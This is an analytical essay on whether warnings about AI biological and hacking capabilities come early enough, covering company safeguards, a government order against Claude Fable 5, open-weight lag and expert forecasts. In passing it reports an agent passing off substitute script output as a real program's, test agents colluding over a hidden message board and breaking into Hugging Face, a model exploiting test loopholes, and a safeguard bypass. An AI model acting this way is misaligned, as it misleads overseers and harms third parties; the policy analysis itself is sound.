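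The new protections included filters that screened prompts and answers, a reward programme for people who found ways past the filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. A model is a very large file, so copying it would take a thief long enough that someone might notice. Anthropic designed the protections mainly against attackers not backed by a government.

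OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was mixed. The agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at repairing laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. At virology troubleshooting, it was no better than its predecessors. SecureBio gave the agent ten World Class Bio questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But when the agent could not run a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

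Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. They thought the agent could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it believed that several small improvements could together push a model over it. This is a good argument, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one could find a minor improvement every time and never act. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations".

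Google DeepMind also added protections that year, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became its first model to trigger an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Three competitors had therefore reached similar conclusions from different tests. All three may have been too cautious, but the decision to add protections did not depend on one company's unusual interpretation of its own results.

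The precautions seem justified because their drawbacks were small compared with the harm they might prevent. They blocked some legitimate questions and used some extra computing power, and the companies could reverse them. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's rating within months. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but asked how quickly it could detect and stop people who tried to exploit the system. That question looked more urgent a year later, after the reports about ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons.

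All three companies could act before release without persuading anyone else, because they had the evidence and controlled the product. But their precautions covered only their own models and could not protect the public from tools made by others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

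### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, including the kind that runs power grids, banks and hospitals. Anthropic was the first to see this warning sign, and it made the warning public but kept the model from general release. It gave access to selected companies and government agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

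This response to the hacking warnings made the best use of lead time, because it gave people outside the company a chance to reduce the danger. SecureBio calls it an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. SecureBio does not say how many flaws defenders fixed, so the size of the success is uncertain.

Defenders had little time to prepare before the public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. The launch date is poor evidence of whether hospitals and electricity companies had enough time to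 repair their software.

### The June order against Fable 5

The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to trusted partners.

The next warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report, but the public did not.

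The government acted within three days of the launch. At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department reportedly gave it 90 minutes, according to SecureBio. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

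Even Anthropic, which had to obey the order, found the evidence behind it hard to examine. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic had to infer which report the officials were relying on.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

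### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own warning that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The public and restricted versions were the same underlying model, so only those safeguards kept ordinary users from its dangerous abilities. An official who hears three days after launch that someone has bypassed them cannot immediately know how serious the problem is. A suspension can be lifted later, whereas the damage from an attack on a hospital network, for example, may be irreversible.

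Officials may also have known more than they shared. Chow reports that they had found ways to bypass the safeguards, possibly more than the one technique in Amazon's report.

Anthropic's case against the order rests on a comparison with other models. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. The bypass therefore gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for narrow bypasses of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has them.

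The form of the order is also hard to defend. It barred foreigners, but the bypass works equally well for an American. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design because its users were trusted organisations working on defence, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. The company also reported that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The testers' agreement is more persuasive because their department issued the order, but it too reached the public through Anthropic.

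On the published evidence, a short suspension to check Amazon's report was defensible, but a 19-day one was not. The most important check was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and Anthropic reported a first answer on the night of the order. Government testers could presumably have made the same comparison over the weekend. Secret evidence of a greater danger might change this judgment, but if the government had such evidence, it could at least have shared it with Anthropic.

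The order did have some useful results. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and quick notice of serious bypasses. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The department can still reimpose them, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce".

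Anthropic wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases through a fair and open process based on technical facts. It has also begun working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scale accounts for how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first measure.

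A similar scale would be harder to use in biology. Programmers can run the same request through ten models in an afternoon and see whether the code works. Someone might need another laboratory trial to find out whether a model with its safeguards bypassed helps a novice more than existing tools do.

The government's next intervention was milder but no more transparent. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group first, after officials raised unspecified security concerns. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, complained that the country now had a government body making enforceable decisions ad hoc and mostly on its own, which was "very much not what anybody wanted".

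### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No malicious user had asked them to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

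By early July, METR had publicly reported similar behaviour. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules and exploited loopholes in its tests more than any model METR had evaluated before. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in *Five Things*, described the model as "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". Cheating on a test and attacking another company both involve a model ignoring limits to get a better result, though cheating is far less serious and the connection is much easier to see afterwards. METR's finding was still a reason to check how well the tests were sealed off.

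According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. By then the evidence was beyond dispute, because another company had already been harmed. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

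OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company's own test was less safe than its product. Evaluators often have to switch safeguards off to measure ability, and the stronger the model, the more the safety of such a test depends on containment. Most biology tests produce only text or computer files, so they don't carry quite the same risk, but a test that let a model operate real laboratory equipment would need similar care.

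### GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's next warning came from its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any field. It released the model two days later.

The evidence was much stronger than in the biological cases of 2025, because OpenAI's staff had watched Astra do what they were worried about and did not need to argue that they couldn't rule the danger out. OpenAI suspected that leaked answers had inflated Astra's perfect score on one hacking test, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

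OpenAI had suspected for some time that Astra might reach the threshold, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. It also trained the model to resist attempts to get past its refusals. In OpenAI's test of this resistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

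That is a big improvement, but about one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's filters and account checks would catch some, so the true risk should be lower. The calculation mainly shows why the company needed several layers of protection.

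OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face behaviour by setting extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it would be more so if Astra rarely recognised tests. Astra mentions being in a test more often than Sol does, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

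The company that built Astra and wanted to sell it also decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders had known that Astra might be Critical, but the rating was confirmed only two days before release, and the full safety report came out with the model. The decision may have been right, but nobody outside the company had time to test it independently and publish an objection before the release. SecureBio, AISI and others had tested versions of Astra beforehand, but none of them could have stopped the release.

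### Promises in the United States

People inside a company, or with private access to its model, saw nearly all these signs first. The public usually found out when the company or a government responded. Several new laws and agreements could change this, but most of the American ones are voluntary.

An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to work with companies on protecting computer systems from attack (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). A testing framework followed in August, under which companies can give the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). This is a useful amount of time, since SecureBio started work on GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before that model's release. But the testing is confidential, so if government scientists found a biological danger, the public might not hear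 about it, though the company presumably would. The threshold for including a model is classified, so outsiders also can't tell whether a company has failed to submit a model that it should have.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now named as SpaceX in official statements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

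The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

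Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The existing deadlines also don't specify what an auditor would examine. An auditor could spend a year checking whether a company follows its own procedures, never run a biology test, and report only to the board. The accord would be much more useful for early warning if it required auditors to test models before release and publish at least a summary.

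### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

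The Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model without waiting for the developer to agree. This gives outside experts a route to officials who can compel a response, which the American agreements do not offer.

The Act does less to inform the public. It defines a serious incident as one that involves actual harm, so an alarming test score doesn't count. Many developers show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

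California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does more to make warnings public. Large developers must publish their safety policies. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may omit details to protect public safety, trade secrets or national security, but must explain the omissions as far as they can.

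The law also requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual injury or a catastrophe that has begun, so Anthropic probably had no duty under this law to report its five biological misuse cases.

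California's law lets the state penalise a company that breaks its own published safety policy, which gives some legal force to thresholds like High and Critical. But the state cannot use the law to stop a company from releasing a model that is too capable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies, and a company can change its policy as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

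| Arrangement | Binding? | Would it make a biological warning public? | Could it force a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | No | No, the tests are confidential | No |
| White House Accord | No | Its published deadlines don't require it | No |
| US export controls | Yes | No, the government need not give reasons | Yes, within hours |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only partly; the AI Office learns first | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
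| California's law | Yes | Yes, in summary, when the model comes out | Only by holding a company to its own policy |

Suppose an outside evaluator found, two weeks before a release, that a model gave novices far more help with a biological weapon than anyone had expected. The company could hold the model back to improve its safeguards, and the public might never hear about it. If the company went ahead, California's law would require it to publish a summary, but only at release. The European Commission could restrict the model if it learned of the finding and acted quickly. The Commerce Department could act the same afternoon, as it did in June, whether or not it had good evidence. If the evaluator had signed an agreement like METR's, it might be unable to warn anyone.

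SecureBio points out that no American rule ensures that developers act on what evaluators find. It suggests that the federal government require independent biological tests of every model it buys or uses, and give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the problems. Most large American developers would probably accept this, because they want government contracts. A company that sells nothing to the government could ignore the requirement, and the legal protection might leave victims without compensation if the tests missed something.

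Powers to restrict a model also work only while its developer controls access to it. The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, people around the world could have downloaded it in the three days before the order, and their copies would have kept working.

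## Whether a warning would come early enough

A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. Evaluators have to detect the dangerous ability and tell others, and then a company or government has to decide what to do and do it. Meanwhile, the ability spreads to people who would misuse it, and they have to carry out the physical work of an attack. The warning is early enough if

detection + publication + decision + response < spread + physical work

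Most would-be attackers can't use a dangerous ability while only closed, well-guarded models have it. That changes when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, called the open-weight lag, is therefore a rough measure of how long the ability takes to spread.

### A worked example

SecureBio found no distinct step up in GPT-6.2 Astra, but suppose it had found a dangerous new ability. SecureBio finished its report 18 days after getting access to the model and published a summary 19 days later, on 2 December 2026. OpenAI released the model 22 days after SecureBio got access. Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models were four months behind on average, or about 120 days. The other three figures in the table are assumptions, included only to show how the comparison works.

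| Stage | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 | SecureBio's dates |
| Publication | 19 | SecureBio's dates |
| Decision | 60 | Assumption |
| Response | 180 | Assumption |
| **Total for defenders** | **277** | |
| Wait until the closed model's release | 22 | SecureBio's dates |
| Open-weight lag | 120 | Epoch AI's average |
| Physical work | 180 | Assumption |
| **Total for attackers** | **322** | |

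The defenders finish 45 days before the attack. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading open-weight model of early December was just 64 days behind when its weights came out. If we use that lag and change nothing else, the attackers need 266 days and the defenders finish 11 days too late.

Other changes matter just as much. With the 64-day lag, defenders would have 8 days to spare if SecureBio told officials privately and they started work without waiting for the public summary. But if attackers could get past the closed model's safeguards on release day, they would not have to wait for an open-weight model, and the defenders would be 75 days late. Evaluators could also easily lose the 45-day margin by missing an ability in one model and noticing it only in the next, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

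The sum also simplifies by treating the stages as consecutive. Attackers can buy equipment and practise before a suitable open-weight model exists, and governments can prepare before anyone finds a dangerous ability.

Different responses also have different deadlines. Screening of DNA orders has to be in place when the attacker places an order, which may be early in the project. In the first version of the example, if the order came 30 days into the physical work, a new screening system would be 105 days late, even though the attack was still months away. Medical treatments could save lives even if they arrived after an attack had begun.

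### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index of ability to the day the open model's weights became public. The 64-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that matched Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier models, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

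An attacker can use whichever model catches up first, so a short lag for one model matters more than long lags for the others. But the 64-day lag is close to a minimum. A closed model slightly better than Fable 5.1 would have kept its lead longer, and on 3 December no open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka also gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that counts up to 3 December instead of the day the weights came out.

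Epoch AI measured the gap differently. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would average six months if the open-weight model had to score higher. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

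*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the point about private tests. It puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range, 6 to 18 months. If the longer estimates are right, the defenders in the example have months to spare.

The lag also depends on the skill. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. UK AISI says the lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare, but warns against drawing conclusions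 about other abilities.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. In a post about biological safeguards, SecureBio wrote that closed models were only about four months ahead, but that figure probably describes general ability, because the underlying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's May estimate. SecureBio could presumably calculate a lag for biology, since it compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models on its own tests in April. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary AI, which would give defenders more time.

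Testers can sometimes issue a warning before a model's weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They found that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best closed models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

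Detection and publication therefore took a week, much less than the 37 days in the example. The testers were this fast partly because they ran only some of their hacking tests. If they had also run biology tests and found something alarming, they would have had four days to persuade a Chinese company to keep the weights private.

### How long decisions and responses take

The US government can act within days, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. But the responses that would still work after an open-weight model is released, such as screening DNA orders and preparing for epidemics, need many more people to cooperate.

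The US government issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010, but 16 years later Congress had still not made screening compulsory. According to *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), a bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening had not advanced between January and October. If the decision in the example took nine months instead of 60 days, the defenders would be more than five months late, even with the longer open-weight lag. Suppliers would then need time to comply, so 180 days for the response may also be optimistic.

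New vaccines are not quick enough either. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but authorisation still came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Scientists also can't properly start work on a vaccine until they know which pathogen they are facing, and they might not learn that from a warning about an AI model.

Governments can stockpile masks and other general supplies before they know which pathogen they will face. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long stockpiling would take if it began only after a warning about AI. But supplies already in a warehouse take little time to deploy, which is a good argument for buying them early. The RAND report on AI and biological weapons, which Axios described in August, says good preparation may also deter attackers.

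### Whether laboratory work leaves enough time

People who expect to have enough time to respond usually point out that a model can't do the laboratory work. NTI calls the gap between what AI can compute and what it can do in a laboratory "a significant constraint". Panjabi notes that an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

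History gives this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks killed nobody. It turned to chemical weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The American and Soviet governments did build working biological weapons during the Cold War, but they had thousands of staff and many years.

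Aum's failure is less reassuring than it looks, because poor scientific decisions seem to have contributed to it and a good model might have corrected some of them. Bad advice also caused some of the failures in the Active Site trial, and newer models avoid several of those mistakes. Aum is also only one cult, which is not enough to estimate how often such groups fail.

An attacker who already has the skills and a laboratory may need far less time. In 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The researchers in Anthropic's five misuse cases have training closer to this scientist's than to a novice's, although nobody has shown that they intended harm.

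Physical work would also stop many attackers altogether, not just delay them. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six parameters, including the number of people with the resources and intent, their chances of technical and operational success, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. As an invented example, suppose ten groups try in a given year and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raised each group's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 26%, even if no group worked any faster.

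Laboratory work may also be getting easier for reasons other than better chatbots. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new people through AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation. Automation matters most here because it could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. However, someone who hires an automated laboratory has to send the work to another organisation, which can notice it.

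The physical work probably gives defenders some time, especially against novices, but how much is uncertain. That time helps only if they use it. If a government waits until it is sure that a model is dangerous, an attacker may finish six months of laboratory work before the government agrees on a response.

### What forecasters expected

The clearest test of whether experts see these abilities coming is a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose.

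The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the rate stayed constant, one such epidemic would occur on average about every 330 years at the lower estimate and about every 67 years at the higher one.

Experts associated AI matching the virologists with a fivefold increase in risk, and most participants did not expect it to happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

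The risk didn't necessarily jump to 1.5%, because experts who imagined AI matching top virologists may have been picturing a model from the 2030s that was also much better at helping people in a laboratory. A model that did well on the test without those other abilities would add less danger than they had in mind. But the survey did show that experts can describe a warning sign precisely and still be badly wrong about when it will appear.

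A follow-up survey suggests that other forecasters did not become more worried. Parry and colleagues, also at the Forecasting Research Institute, began it after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. They asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The second survey's definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the estimate should have been slightly higher if nothing else had changed. But the participants were different, and some may not have known about o3's result.

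After learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in the Active Site trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. The median fell only slightly, to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the main tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate given that result was 0.7%. These forecasters would therefore treat a strong laboratory result as a warning, but a weaker one than the earlier group had expected from the virology test.

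The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the follow-up, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The estimates were much closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group rather than from better evidence.

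The choice of experts may also skew survey results. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an online review of such surveys, criticises another study for choosing people who already worried about existential risks. The review also covers a 2025 survey of a broader group, but that group still included people from biosecurity workshops and think tanks, who may worry more than other biologists. Bettelheim and Owens report a newer survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of a biological weapon or would within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, the result doesn't show how many thought AI had already increased the risk.

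Experts in the 2025 survey were more optimistic about prevention. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 0.4% if governments and companies also took strong precautions. These included making DNA companies screen their customers and orders, protecting models against jailbreaks, and requiring frontier models to be closed. The 0.4% estimate assumes much stronger protections than exist now, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months and US law still doesn't require screening.

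### Whether anyone could recognise the sign

SecureBio doubts that biology will have one obvious moment to act. In hacking, a model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and carry out the attack on a computer, so experts could describe the milestones fairly clearly in advance. A biological attack still requires a person to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. SecureBio expects the danger to emerge "along a spectrum of uplift". Several models in a row might each help a little more than the last, without any of them clearly being the one governments should stop.

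A government that waits for an unmistakable jump in capability could wait through many releases with mixed results. In recent tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on some biology tests and worse on others, which gave officials no obvious reason to treat the two models differently.

But people can set a threshold even where there is no natural one. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at a particular blood alcohol level, yet countries set legal limits because the police need something they can measure. SecureBio's own proposal for standard tests would make it easier to set similar limits for models. SecureBio acknowledges that someone would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a limit and what happens next.

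Hacking also shows that a clear threshold isn't enough. SecureBio argues that Claude Mythos should not have been such a shock, since experts had warned for years that models were passing the relevant milestones. Governments still had to improvise. Biology has already had at least one warning sign that was easy to recognise, but it was harder to know what to do about it. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what it would mean if AI matched top virologists on a particular test, and then a model did so.

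### Warnings with no action attached

Panjabi argues that the main problem is a lack of plans, and illustrates this with a case from 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the White House wanted to know whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a possible pandemic. Health officials compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years and found no unexpected rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting. If the virus had been spreading between people, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

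For AI, Panjabi writes, "no one had decided in advance" what should follow when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Panjabi therefore proposes three triggers, each with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
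| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

Agreeing on an action early removes most of the decision time. In the version of the worked example with a 64-day lag, cutting the decision from 60 days to zero turns a response that is 11 days late into one that is 49 days early. Faster publication would save less, because publication takes only 19 days in the example.

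The specific pairs are less convincing. Governments would need several of the actions already in place to notice the trigger. Officials can't reliably identify an order as AI-generated unless the design tool already adds a watermark or someone can trace the sequence. Testing models before release is a way to find out whether they help novices, so it makes little sense to start only after a novice has succeeded. These measures should be in place now, and the triggers should lead to something further, such as restricting a model or releasing emergency money for treatments.

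The wording would also cause arguments. AI has already helped novices outperform experts on some written virology tests, and the UK AI Security Institute says novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* almost treats that finding as meeting the first trigger. But the institute's published comparison with people who had only the internet measured whether participants could write feasible protocols, not whether they could carry them out, so another reader could reasonably say the trigger hasn't been met. "Sustained transmission between people" was a much better trigger because officials could check it against hospital records.

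An order for a dangerous sequence would be a clearer warning, but it would come late. If the attacker placed it 30 days into the physical work in the example, 150 days would remain, while deciding and responding would take 240. The order would work as a trigger only if suppliers already knew to refuse it and whom to call.

Panjabi also goes too far in saying that nothing followed from earlier warnings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so under policies that tied safeguards to levels of ability. Those policies are the kind of trigger-and-action plans Panjabi wants, but they bind only the companies that wrote them. Governments, DNA suppliers and hospitals have no comparable plan for when an open-weight model reaches the same level.

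### Whether the signs exaggerate the danger

A sceptic could accept most of this and still object that there has been little to respond to. Models have outscored virologists since 2025, yet the novices in the Active Site trial were no more likely to complete the main tasks with AI than without it. Forecasters who saw that result became slightly less worried. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient. On this view, officials who tie drastic actions to test scores would restrict useful research because of a mostly theoretical danger.

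The forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Both mistakes support part of the argument, because they suggest that test scores rise faster than practical help does. Anyone who treats a high score as a measure of danger will therefore tend to be alarmed too early.

But a warning is partly meant to raise alarm early. If a test score rises a year before models can help someone carry out an attack, it will look like a false alarm for that year. The sceptics' best laboratory evidence also comes from novices using mid-2025 models, so it gives little reassurance about a trained scientist using a model from late 2026.

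The strength of the objection also depends on the response. It is a good reason not to ban a model because of one exam result, since a ban would be expensive and the exam may mean little. It is a much weaker argument against DNA screening, which would also help stop attackers who don't use AI, or against stockpiles that would be useful in a natural epidemic. Governments could begin both without settling how dangerous current models are, and both take so long that governments that wait for better evidence could finish too late.
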